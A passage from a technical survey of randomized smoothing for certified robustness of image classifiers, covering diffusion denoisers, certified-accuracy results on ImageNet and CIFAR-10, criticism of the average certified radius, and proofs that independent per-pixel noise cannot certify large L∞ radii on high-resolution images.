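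To generate a picture, a diffusion model runs hundreds of small denoising steps. Carlini and colleagues run it once and take its best single guess at the clean image. The guess is blurry, but it is mostly faithful. The full process gives sharper pictures and fills in details that were never there, sometimes turning the object into something else. (A more advanced sampler without fresh randomness did beat the single step on CIFAR-10, at the price of 35 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy.)

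On 1,000 ImageNet images, with 10,000 votes each, certified accuracy was 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0. Ordinary accuracy at σ = 0.25 was 82.8%, compared with 67% in 2019. But certified accuracy at a radius of 3.0 was only 13.1%, well below SmoothAdv's. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is very strong, the denoiser adds content that wasn't in the original image, making some copies look like another class.

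The smaller number of votes probably also contributed. With σ = 1.0 and 10,000 votes, an image reaches a certified radius of 3.0 only if at most 3 votes (0.03%) are for other classes. With 100,000 votes, the limit is about 100 (0.1%).

Diffusion accounts for only part of the gain, because the classifier was also far larger than a ResNet-50 and had been trained on more data. Carlini and colleagues separated these effects on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.5, a smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7% certified accuracy, while a large one pretrained on a bigger dataset reached 63.0%. Fine-tuning the smaller classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%, so most of its disadvantage came from not having been trained on the denoiser's output.

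To find out why a diffusion model denoises better than a network built for denoising, they also trained seven diffusion models on different ranges of noise and classified the images each one denoised at σ = 0.5. Accuracy was 60.1% with the model trained only at σ = 0.5 and 72.3% with the one trained on the full range, so training at other noise levels evidently improves denoising at this one.

### Fine-tuning for the denoiser's mistakes

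*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same mismatch between denoised images and the classifier's training data. The denoiser estimates the noise and subtracts it, so the classifier receives the clean image plus σ times the error in that estimate. This scaled error grows with σ and can move the image away from the training data. Fine-tuning on images denoised from random noise helps with typical errors. To handle more harmful ones, Hedayatnia and colleagues draw a noise vector, shift it in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, denoise the resulting noisy image, and train the classifier on the output.

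On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy of 74% at a radius of 0.5, 64% at 1.0, 40% at 2.0 and 29% at 3.0. These figures come from only 100 images, so the standard error is 4 or 5 points and the 74% is not clearly better than the 71.1% reported in 2022. Their own version of the 2022 method, without fine-tuning, got 62% at 0.5. Differences in setup explain much of the gap between that and 71.1%, since they didn't run σ = 0.25, and at σ = 0.5 Carlini and colleagues got 67.8% with a classifier more than three times as large. The comparison within their own experiment is therefore more informative. At a radius of 3.0, certified accuracy rose from 13% without fine-tuning to 22% with random fine-tuning and 29% with adversarial fine-tuning.

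The following table collects the ImageNet results, in per cent.

| Classifier | Year | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (Lecuyer and colleagues) | 2018 | 16 | – | – | – |
| ResNet-50 trained with noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 2019 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| ResNet-50 with SmoothAdv (Salman and colleagues) | 2019 | 56 | 43 | 28 | 20 |
| Custom denoiser (*Denoised Smoothing*) | 2020 | 33 | 14 | – | – |
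| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 2022 | 71 | 54 | 30 | 13 |
| Diffusion denoiser, adversarial fine-tuning (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 2025 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

The SmoothAdv figure at 1.0 is from Sun and colleagues. I left out the 2026 results for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which are far higher, because its radii aren't based on a bound on how often the real network predicts each class under noise.

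No row describes a single classifier, because each entry uses the σ that suits its radius. Someone who deploys the 2022 method has to settle on one noise level. At σ = 1.0, which a radius of 2.0 requires, certified accuracy at 0.5 is 50%, not 71%. (Choosing σ separately for each input sounds like a way out, but it raises problems of its own.)

### Why the average radius misleads

Many papers summarize such results with the average certified radius, which is the mean of R over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using this metric.

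Their simplest objection to average certified radius is that a useless classifier can score well. Take a test set split evenly between two classes, with σ = 1. One classifier always gives the same answer, so it is right on half of the images and certifies each of those at the largest radius the number of votes allows. Another is right on every image, with a top-class probability of 0.9. With 100 votes per image, the useful classifier has the higher average, 0.756 to 0.750. With 200 votes, the constant classifier leads by 0.913 to 0.909. It stays ahead with more votes because its average keeps growing, while the useful classifier's can never exceed 1.28.

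The cause is that Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1. Raising the top-class probability from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds as much to the average as raising the certified radius from 0 to 0.76σ on a hard one. An image whose top-class probability stays below one half adds nothing, so judging methods by this average gives researchers little reason to improve results on such images.

Sun and colleagues found that training methods had increased the average certified radius by favouring easy images. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, plain noise training has an average radius of 0.562 and an ordinary accuracy of 68.7%. CAT-RS, which has the highest average radius of the methods they compared, certifies easy images at larger radii but classifies fewer images correctly, with an average radius of 0.757 and an accuracy of 62.3%. Of ten papers from leading conferences that customised the base network and claimed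 the best results, seven based that claim on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

One training method deliberately exploits the average certified radius as a metric. It modifies plain noise training by discarding hard images partway through, showing the network easy images more often, and choosing noise vectors that still fool the network on those easy images. The method achieved the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels, and on ImageNet it achieved between 85% and 97% of the best specialised methods' gain over plain training. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy fell from 51.5% to 42.0%, while certified accuracy at a radius of 2.5 rose from 2.3% to 16.1%.

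Those gains at large radii are real, as Sun and colleagues say, and some users might want them. Others would not, because a face-recognition system, for example, could have an excellent average while permanently failing to learn certain people's faces. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting either the best certified accuracy at each radius, as in the table above, or the whole distribution of top-class probabilities over the test set. A reader can use the distribution to work out the certificates for any number of votes.

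### Lipschitz networks at the same radii

The main competing method on ImageNet is LipNeXt (Hu et al., 2026), a network whose layers can't increase the distance between two inputs. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they only rotate or reflect vectors. It combines information from neighbouring parts of the image by shifting some features one position sideways, up or down. Its nonlinear step takes the absolute value of some features and leaves the rest unchanged. A perturbation of length r can therefore move the output by at most r, and the prediction is safe if the winning class's lead is too large for that movement to overturn. One run of the network gives both the prediction and the radius, with no sampling and no failure rate.

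On ImageNet, smoothing has much higher certified accuracy than Lipschitz networks at the same radius. At a radius of 1.0, the largest LipNeXt model, with two billion parameters, reaches 22.4%, while Cohen and colleagues reached 37% with a smoothed ResNet-50 in 2019 and diffusion denoising reached 54% in 2022. Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, where LipNeXt reaches 41.2%. The smoothing papers don't report that radius, but certified accuracy can't rise as the radius grows, so the 49% and 71% that smoothing achieved at 0.5 are lower bounds on its accuracy at 0.14.

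LipNeXt and smoothing are closer on CIFAR-10. With extra training images from a diffusion model, LipNeXt reaches a certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. The best smoothed classifier of Carlini and colleagues reaches 79.3% at 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5. Certified accuracy cannot increase with radius, so smoothing has at least 65.5% at 0.42 and is ahead there. These results are not enough to rank the two methods at 0.14 and 0.28.

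Lipschitz networks also trade off ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy at larger radii, as smoothing does through σ. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for the two radii, and the model for radius 1.0 has an ordinary accuracy of 41.0%, compared with 57.0% for the other. The gap to smoothing may narrow, since the previous Lipschitz model had a certified accuracy of only 14.2% at radius 1.0 and larger versions of LipNeXt keep improving. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping at around 64 layers.

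Hu and colleagues' much stronger objection to smoothing is about computation. Every certificate takes thousands of runs of the network, and with a diffusion model in front, each run takes a lot of computation. They also argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, and that lowering the chance would take many more noisy copies. I don't find this convincing, because cutting the failure rate a hundredfold without adding copies barely shrinks the radius.

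## Converting an L2 radius to L∞ and the effect of image resolution

All the certified accuracies above are for perturbations with a limited L2 norm. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) call L∞ the most standard choice for adversarial examples and say that limits of 8 and 16 levels out of 255 have received significant attention in computer vision. An L2 certificate always implies an L∞ certificate, but the L∞ radius is very small for a large image.

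### The corners of the cube

Suppose an attacker may change each of the d values by at most r. Then each δᵢ² is at most r², and adding them up gives

‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) ≤ r√d.

The two sides are equal when every value changes by exactly r, up or down. The allowed perturbations therefore fill a cube with 2^d corners, all at a distance of r√d from the centre. An L2 certificate of radius R covers the whole cube as long as the corners are within R, so it gives an L∞ certificate of radius

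R_∞ = R/√d.

Salman and colleagues used this conversion in 2019 and called it naive. For an ImageNet image, √d is about 388, so the running example's L2 radius of 0.58 becomes an L∞ radius of 0.0015, or 0.38/255. Pixel values in the usual 8-bit format change in steps of 1/255, so no other 8-bit image lies within that radius of the original. Even if all 100,000 votes went to class A, the L∞ radius at σ = 0.25 would be only 0.63/255.

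The following table shows the L2 radius needed for some common L∞ limits.

| L∞ limit | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| 2/255 | 0.435 | 3.04 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.09 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 24.3 |

With p_A = 0.99, certifying an L∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet would require a σ of 5.2. The noise on each pixel value would have a standard deviation more than five times the range from black to white.

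### Why the conversion is exact for Gaussian noise

R/√d is the largest L∞ radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. The corners of any larger L∞ ball are more than R from the image in L2 distance, so by Theorem 2, for each corner there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed version classifies that corner differently from the image.

In the running example, for the corner where every value rises by the same amount, such a classifier averages all 150,528 values in the noisy copy and returns A unless that average is more than 0.38 levels above the original image's. The noise mostly cancels in the average, which has a standard deviation of only σ/√d, or 0.16 levels, so the noise pushes the average over the threshold on just 1% of copies. The attacker's changes all go in the same direction, so they do not cancel. Raising every value by 0.39 levels raises the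 average by the same amount, and the smoothed classifier no longer returns A.

As with L2, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one for other classifiers. For example, suppose a classifier reads only a patch of 10 × 10 pixels (300 values) and returns A unless the patch's average has risen by more than 8.6 levels. It also has p_A = 0.99, so it gets the same L∞ certificate of 0.38/255. But to fool its smoothed version, an attacker has to change some values by at least 8.6 levels, about 22 times the certified amount.

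### Other norms

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give the conversion for every Lp norm with p of at least 2:

R_p = R/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

It follows from the power-mean inequality, by which the root mean square of the changes is never larger than their p-th power mean:

(Σ|δᵢ|²/d)^(1/2) ≤ (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ/d)^(1/p).

Multiplying both sides by √d turns the left side into the L2 norm and the right side into d^(1/2 − 1/p) times the Lp norm. The two sides are again equal when every value changes by the same amount, so the same corner shows that the conversion is exact for every p above 2.

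In the running example, the certified radius is 0.080 in the L3 norm and 0.030 in the L4 norm. Both are much larger than the L∞ radius of 0.0015, but a perturbation of either size, spread evenly over the image, still changes each value by only 0.38/255.

For p between 1 and 2, the L2 norm of a perturbation is never larger than its Lp norm, so the certified L2 radius R is also a certified Lp radius. The dimension reduces the radius only when p is above 2.

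### Certified accuracy at 2/255

CIFAR-10 images are small enough for the conversion to be useful. An L∞ limit of 2/255 requires an L2 radius of 0.435, and Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of test images at that radius with a model whose ordinary accuracy was 86.2%. This was the best result among the models in their paper, some of which they trained with extra images.

Blum and colleagues left out models that used extra data, pretraining or ensembles. They trained their own base classifier with noise and TRADES, an adversarial training method whose loss has two parts. The first is the usual classification loss on a noisy image. The second, which they weighted six times as heavily, measures how much an adversarial perturbation of length up to 0.435 can change the network's output under the same noise.

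The smoothed classifier reached 62.6% at σ = 0.12. With 100,000 votes per image, the largest L2 radius that sampling can certify at that noise level is 0.46, just above the 0.435 needed for an L∞ radius of 2/255. An image therefore gets a certificate at 2/255 only if at most 3 of its votes go to other classes.

The two groups compared their results with several other methods. Carmon et al. (2019) also used smoothing, with extra unlabelled images. The other methods analyse the network itself: the interval bounds of Gowal et al., the convex relaxation of Wong et al., and the methods of Mirman et al. (2018), Xiao et al. (2019) and Zhang et al. (2020). The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10.

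| Method | Certified at 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv, best of all models (Salman and colleagues) | 68.2 | 86.2 |
| Smoothing with extra unlabelled images (Carmon and colleagues) | 63.8 | 80.7 |
| Smoothing with TRADES (Blum and colleagues) | 62.6 | 78.8 |
| SmoothAdv without extra data (Salman and colleagues) | 60.8 | 82.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Convex relaxation (Wong and colleagues) | 53.9 | 68.3 |
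| Mirman and colleagues | 52.2 | 62.0 |
| Interval bounds (Gowal and colleagues) | 50.0 | 70.2 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 45.9 | 61.1 |

An ensemble of convex-relaxation networks reached 63.6%, but its ordinary accuracy was only 64.1%.

In 2020, a method designed for L2 had the best certified L∞ accuracy in these comparisons. Blum and colleagues suggest that security-critical tasks need at least 70% certified accuracy, which no method reached even at a radius of 2/255.

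Training methods for ReLU networks have since caught up. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) start with a teacher network that has had strong adversarial training but is hard to certify. They train a second network of the same architecture to give adversarial images the class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean versions. Another term in the loss keeps the second network's interval bounds tight enough for a verifier to use.

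This certifies 65.1% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 79.2%. The method in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) certifies 64.6%. Both figures are higher than the 2020 smoothing results without extra data but lower than the 68.2%. Neither method needs random sampling to certify an image.

Smoothing does worse at 8/255, which needs an L2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10. The best SmoothAdv classifiers certify 24% of images at a radius of 1.75, or 25% with extra data. Melis and colleagues certify 35.8% of images at 8/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 53.7%. Lipschitz networks do better still, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* describes them as the unquestioned state of the art at this limit.

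On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues certified 38.2% of images at an L∞ radius of 1/255, compared with 28.6% for the classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. They rounded the L2 radius to 1.5, so the figures at exactly 1/255 may be slightly lower. Certifying 2/255 needs an L2 radius of 3.04, at which the best SmoothAdv classifiers certify between 17% and 20% of images. Certifying 8/255 needs an L2 radius of 12.2, more than three times the largest radius in their ImageNet results. In 2026, Lin and colleagues still described certified L∞ radii for smoothing as inherently small.

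### Enlarging a picture

The factor of √d might matter less if larger images could tolerate more noise, because σ, and with it R, could then grow with the resolution. Neighbouring pixels in a large photograph show nearly the same thing, so a classifier can average over them and remove much of the noise. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a hummingbird at 56 × 56 and 224 × 224 pixels, both with noise at σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognise in the large version but not in the small one.

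Suppose g′ is a smoothed classifier for images of k × k pixels, with base classifier f′ and noise level σ′. For an image x of 2k × 2k pixels, let x′ be the k × k image obtained by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels, separately for each colour. By their Proposition 7, there is a smoothed classifier g for the larger images that gives every x the same class as g′ gives x′, with twice the certified L2 radius.

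The proof constructs g. Its base classifier f averages the blocks and passes the small image to f′, and its noise level is σ = 2σ′. Each value in the small image is then the average of four values from the large one, whose noise terms are independent and have variance (2σ′)². The average of the four noise terms has variance

4 × (2σ′)²/4² = σ′².

The blocks do not overlap, so the averaged noise is also independent across the values of the small image. After averaging, a noisy copy of x has the same distribution as a noisy copy of x′ at noise level σ′. So f returns each class with the same probability as f′, and p_A and p_B do not change. The radius in Theorem 1 is proportional to σ, so it doubles.

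However, the large image has four times as many values as the small one, so √d doubles too. If the small image has dimension d′ and certified radius R′, the L∞ radius of the large one is

2R′/√(4d′) = R′/√d′.

Enlarging the image thus leaves the L∞ radius unchanged. Averaging reduces independent noise but not a change that all four values share. An attacker who brightens every pixel of the large image by one level also brightens every pixel of the small image by the same amount.

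The doubled L2 radius is not much of a gain either. Enlarging images by turning each pixel into a 2 × 2 block also doubles the L2 distance between them, so the certified radius is the same as before relative to those distances.

Blum and colleagues tested the rule that the L∞ radius is proportional to σ/√d by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 pixels to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64. They raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and scaled the training perturbations the same way. The three networks had similar certified accuracy at each L∞ radius, which Blum and colleagues take as support for the rule. Proposition 7 would also lead one to expect this result, since the enlarged images contain no new information.

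### Harder pictures

To study the effect of resolution at a fixed σ, Kumar and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels and trained a separate network for each size, including the original 32 × 32. They added the noise after shrinking, then repeated pixels to bring each noisy image back to 32 × 32, so that all networks had the same number of parameters. For each network, they certified 500 test images and reported the median radius.

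At σ = 0.12, the L∞ radius grew with image size because the networks classified larger images much more reliably under noise. If p_A had been the same at every size, the radius would have halved each time the width doubled. The increase in p_A could outweigh this effect because R is very sensitive to p_A when p_A is not far above one half. For example, raising p_A from 0.6 to 0.75 multiplies R by 2.7, more than offsetting a doubling of √d.

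Their results at higher noise levels fit Proposition 7 well. They tried σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The highest level at which they could certify the median image was 0.12 for 8 × 8 pixels, 0.25 for 16 × 16 and 0.5 for 32 × 32, so it roughly doubled each time the width doubled.

The growth at fixed σ has a limit, because sampling caps the certified L2 radius at 3.81σ and therefore the L∞ radius at 3.81σ/√d. At σ = 0.12, the L∞ cap is 2.1/255 for a 32 × 32 image but only 0.3/255 for a 224 × 224 image, even if the network classifies every noisy copy correctly.

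Kumar and colleagues consider the shrunken images an artificial case, because people usually collect high-resolution images for tasks that cannot be done at low resolution. They therefore compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25, using the ImageNet certificates that Cohen and colleagues had released. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values, so its L∞ radius would be one seventh as large at equal p_A. The median L2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet, so the L∞ radius shrank by nearly a factor of seven.

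ImageNet differs from an enlarged CIFAR-10 because its task is harder. Suppose two pictures of different classes differ by c in each of m values. The L2 distance between them is c√m, while the noise along the line between them has a standard deviation of σ, regardless of m. Doubling the width and height of both pictures multiplies m by four and doubles the distance, so the classifier can tolerate twice the noise.

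Now suppose the classes are two species of bird that differ only in the shape of the beak. The beak is visible only at high resolution, but it covers a small part of the photograph. The other pixels add to d without adding to the distance between the two species. Raising σ in proportion to √d would hide the beak, so σ and R must stay roughly the same, and R/√d falls as d grows.

Averaging does not help much here, because it removes fine detail along with the noise. Certifying an L∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet at p_A = 0.99 requires σ = 5.2. At that level, averaging blocks of 7 × 7 pixels would leave a 32 × 32 thumbnail with a noise level of 0.75. A classifier would then have to pick the right one of 1,000 categories from such a thumbnail 99% of the time. On CIFAR-10, which has images of the same size but only ten categories, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was right on 66% of images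 at a lower noise level of 0.5.

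## The limit for independent noise on each pixel

Increasing the Gaussian noise cannot recover the factor of √d, because the noise obscures the image before the radius grows enough. Kumar and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on the curse of dimensionality, proved that changing the shape of the noise cannot improve the rate for any p above 2 if every pixel value gets its own independent draw from one distribution. The certified Lp radius then shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is the rate for Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other noise shapes would suit other Lp norms.

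### A classifier that adds up the pixels

Their Theorem 1 assumes that the noise distribution is symmetric about zero and has a finite standard deviation σ. It applies to probability-only certificates, so a single counterexample classifier is enough to prove the limit. The classifier in the proof depends only on the sum of the pixel values, much like the averaging classifier that limited the Gaussian certificate.

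1. Let S be the sum of the d noise values. The variances of independent draws add, so S has variance dσ² and standard deviation σ√d. It is also symmetric about zero.
2. Let f compare the pixel sum of a noisy copy with that of x. On a noisy copy of x, the difference is S. The classifier returns A if the difference is at most s_A and B if it is above s_B, with thresholds that give these events probabilities p_A and p_B. The other classes share whatever lies between.
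3. The attacker adds the same small amount t to every pixel value, which raises the difference to S + td. Now f returns A when S ≤ s_A − td and B when S > s_B − td. By symmetry, the second event is as likely as S < td − s_B. So B catches up with A once td − s_B exceeds s_A − td, which means t > (s_A + s_B)/2d.
4. Chebyshev's inequality limits the thresholds. A variable with mean 0 and standard deviation τ is at least s away from 0 with probability at most τ²/s², and by symmetry at most half of that is on the positive side. S exceeds s_A with probability 1 − p_A, so s_A ≤ σ√d/√(2(1 − p_A)). In the same way, s_B ≤ σ√d/√(2p_B).
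5. The perturbation has an Lp norm of t·d^(1/p). Putting the thresholds into step 3 gives

R_p ≤ σ/(2√2·d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

Step 1 is the only one that uses independence, and it would work equally well for values that are merely uncorrelated. (Positively correlated noise has a larger sum, so ruling it out takes a different proof.)

The limit does not depend on the dimension d when p = 2 and grows with d when p is below 2, so the theorem is a restriction only when p is above 2.

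In the running example, σ√d is 97, and Chebyshev's inequality limits both thresholds to at most 686. Dividing 686 by the 150,528 pixel values gives 0.0046, or about 1.2/255. No symmetric, independent noise with σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99 can certify a larger L∞ radius. This limit is about three times the 0.38/255 that Gaussian noise certifies.

Even that factor comes mostly from Chebyshev's inequality, which must hold even for very strange noise. Suppose the noise leaves 98% of copies untouched and, in nearly all the others, changes a single pixel value by 686 up or down. Its standard deviation is still 0.25 per value, and the pixel-sum thresholds are close to the maximum. But this noise certifies nothing, because most noisy copies are identical to the input, and a base classifier could return A on the original image and B on the perturbed one. For noise of any fixed shape, the sum of 150,528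 draws is close to normal, by the central limit theorem. The pixel-sum classifier then limits the L∞ radius to about σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d, which is the Gaussian radius.

### A sharper limit when p_A is close to 1

The bound from Chebyshev's inequality gets looser as p_A approaches 1. If all 100,000 votes go to A, the lower bound on p_A is 0.99993, and Theorem 1 then allows an L∞ radius of up to 14/255 in the running example. A certificate at that radius would be very useful, but Theorem 1 doesn't show that any noise can achieve it.

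Kumar and colleagues therefore also proved a sharper limit for generalized Gaussian noise, whose density is proportional to exp(−|z/λ|^k), where λ sets the scale and k the shape. The noise is Laplace when k = 1 and Gaussian when k = 2, and it approaches uniform noise between −λ and λ as k grows.

They replaced Chebyshev's inequality with Chernoff's, which uses the average of an exponential instead of the variance:

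P(S ≥ s) ≤ e^(−us)·(E[e^(uε₁)])^d for any u > 0,

where ε₁ is the noise on one pixel value. For shapes with k of at least 1, the average on the right is largest for Laplace noise of the same variance, where it equals 1/(1 − σ²u²/2). That is at most e^(σ²u²) unless u is large. Choosing the best u gives P(S ≥ s) ≤ exp(−s²/4dσ²), and the rest of the proof goes through as before:

R_p ≤ σ/d^(1/2 − 1/p) × (√ln(1/(1 − p_A)) + √ln(1/p_B)).

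(The formula fails only when 1 − p_A or p_B is around e^(−d) or smaller, which no experiment could detect.)

The table compares the two limits with the L∞ radius that Gaussian noise certifies, in pixel levels out of 255, for an ImageNet image at σ = 0.25 with p_B = 1 − p_A.

| p_A | Gaussian certificate | Chebyshev limit | Chernoff limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.38 | 1.16 | 0.71 |
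| 0.999 | 0.51 | 3.67 | 0.86 |
| 0.9999 | 0.61 | 11.6 | 1.00 |

With these constants, the Chernoff limit is tighter when p_A is above about 0.96. In the last three rows, it is within a factor of two of the Gaussian certificate, so another noise distribution from this family would improve the certificate very little at best.

### Why the Gaussian does best

Work on differential privacy explains why the shape of the noise matters so little. Privacy researchers also add noise to a list of numbers to hide a shift, and they want to use as little noise as possible. Dong, Su and Zhang (2021), in *A Central Limit Theorem for Differentially Private Query Answering*, studied which noise does this best. The choice matters for a single number, where Laplace noise with its tails cut off, for example, can meet a common privacy standard with less error than Gaussian noise. But they proved that a large class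 of noise distributions hides almost every shift just as Gaussian noise would when the list is long. In their numerical tests, 30 dimensions were enough to see this.

The reason is another central limit theorem, this time for the likelihood ratio. When the attacker adds t to every value, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum of d small independent terms, one per pixel value. For smooth noise this sum is close to normal, as it is exactly for Gaussian noise. Only one property of the noise matters in the end, its Fisher information I, which is the average squared slope of the log density. It measures how visible a tiny shift is in a single noisy value. The two clouds are about as easy to tell apart as two Gaussians that lie t√(dI) standard deviations apart, so the L∞ radius is at most about

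Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√(dI).

The Cramér–Rao inequality implies that I is at least 1/σ², and only the Gaussian reaches this minimum. Dong and colleagues use the same inequality to show that Gaussian noise gives the best trade-off between privacy and error among the distributions their theorem covers.

Laplace noise has I = 2/σ², so its radius is the Gaussian radius divided by √2. In the running example, that is 0.27/255, compared with 0.38/255 for the Gaussian. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) instead derives the Laplace radius with a slope argument like the second proof of the L2 radius.

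The formula also covers some noise that Theorem 1 leaves out, such as Cauchy noise. The Cauchy distribution has infinite variance, so Chebyshev's inequality gives no limit. But its Fisher information is finite and positive, so the L∞ radius for a given scale still falls in proportion to 1/√d.

Dong and colleagues' theorem has exceptions for shifts concentrated on a few values, because a central limit theorem needs many terms. Attacks under an L1 limit tend to be shifts of this kind. The shape of the noise can therefore make a difference against L1 attacks, but very little against L∞ attacks, where the attacker changes every value at once.

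### Noise with hard edges

Uniform noise in a cube, which adds an independent draw between −b and b to each pixel value, is far worse than Gaussian noise for certifying L∞ radii, even though the L∞ ball is itself a cube. Kumar and colleagues proved that the certified Lp radius under uniform noise shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1 − 1/p), which for L∞ means 1/d instead of the 1/√d for Gaussian noise.

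The proof compares volumes. Around x, the noisy copies fill a cube with sides of length 2b. If the attacker adds t to every value, the whole cube moves, and the old and new cubes share the fraction

v = (1 − t/2b)^d

of their volume. The worst base classifier returns A on the part of the old cube that the new one has left behind, and another class B on the part that only the new cube covers. This part of the new cube was empty before, so giving it to B does not lower p_A. Class A's share of the vote drops from p_A to p_A − (1 − v). With two classes, A keeps its majority only if v is above 3/2 − p_A, which gives

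R_∞ = 2b(1 − (3/2 − p_A)^(1/d)).

For large d this is about 2b·ln(1/(3/2 − p_A))/d, and even at p_A = 1 it is only 1.39b/d.

A standard deviation of 0.25 requires b = 0.43, or about 110 levels out of 255. With p_A = 0.99, the certified L∞ radius is then 0.001/255, nearly 400 times smaller than with Gaussian noise. A noisy copy leaves the old cube if any one of its values crosses an edge. At this radius, each value has only a 1 in 224,000 chance of crossing, but there are 150,528 values, so at least one crosses in 49% of noisy copies. Certifying a radius of one level out of 255 would require noise with a standard deviation about 250 times the range from black to white.

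If the attacker changes only one pixel value, the cubes are offset along one axis, and their overlap no longer has the exponent d. Uniform noise in a cube therefore has an L1 radius of 2b(p_A − ½) in any dimension. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, it certified 55% of ImageNet images at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 25% at 4.0, compared with 48% and 14% for Laplace noise. Cohen and colleagues were right that other noise could suit other norms, but uniform noise in a cube suits L1 rather than L∞.

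Kumar and colleagues also consider noise spread uniformly over an L1 ball, the many-dimensional version of a diamond. The proof for this noise needs a change to only one pixel value. If the ball has radius b and the attacker moves it by t along one axis, the overlap is a smaller L1 ball of radius b − t/2, which has a fraction (1 − t/(2b))^d of the original volume. For p_A = 0.99, this limits t to about 1.35b/d. The limit holds for every Lp norm because a change to one value has the same size in all of them.

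The 1/d rate is worse than the Gaussian rate of 1/√d only if b stays fixed as the dimension grows. Most of an L1 ball's volume is close to its surface, where the d absolute values add up to about b, so each one is typically only about b/d. To keep a standard deviation of σ per pixel value, b has to grow to about σd/√2. The limit then becomes 0.95σ, which does not depend on d. In the running example this is 61/255, which is too large to be a useful restriction. The pixel-sum argument gives a much stronger limit of 1.2/255. That limit still applies because the values in an L1 ball, though not independent, are uncorrelated and have a symmetric sum.

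### Matching the noise to the norm

Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, came at the problem from the other side, by trying to build the certificates. He used generalized Gaussian noise of shape p against Lp attacks and measured the distance between the two clouds by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For p = 4, the divergence is

‖δ‖₄⁴/λ⁴ + 2.03·‖δ‖₂²/λ²,

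and with p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the prediction is safe as long as this stays below 1.61.

The L2 norm still appears in the inequality, even though the noise was tailored to L4. It matters most for perturbations spread over the whole image, whose L2 norm can be d^(1/4) times their L4 norm. For a CIFAR-10 image and λ = 1, the inequality certifies an L4 radius of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for Gaussian noise with the same variance.

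Hayes plots certified accuracy against the radius for L3, L4 and L5 and concludes that radii for norms other than L1 and L2 can be non-negligible. But for L4 he sets the permitted L2 norm equal to the permitted L4 norm. With λ = 1, this raises the radius to 0.78, for perturbations whose L2 norm is also below 0.78. The L2 norm of a perturbation is never smaller than its L4 norm, so the L4 condition is redundant and the result is an L2 certificate. The L3 and L5 curves show L1 certificates for the same reason.

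He then argues that the radius vanishes as p grows. The divergence for shape p has terms whose coefficients increase without limit, so at a fixed λ the permitted perturbation shrinks to zero. This result is weaker than Kumar and colleagues' because it limits one certificate instead of every probability-only certificate. The paper presents the result as a curse of dimensionality, but the dimension does not appear in the argument. As p grows, the noise approaches uniform noise in a cube. Any shift moves part of the cube outside its original position, which makes the divergence infinite, even for a single pixel value. For b = 0.43 and p_A = 0.99, uniform noise on one value has a true certified radius of 0.42, but the certificate based on the divergence gives a radius of zero.

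Hayes also asks whether a finite p could approximate L∞. He requires the volumes of the unit Lp and L∞ balls to agree within 1%, which on ImageNet takes a p of about 1.35 million. This test is stricter than necessary, because the Lp and L∞ norms of any perturbation agree within 1% once p reaches about 1,200. But noise with a p that large is nearly uniform on a cube, so its density drops almost as abruptly at the cube's boundary as that of uniform noise.

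### Whether the shape changes p_A

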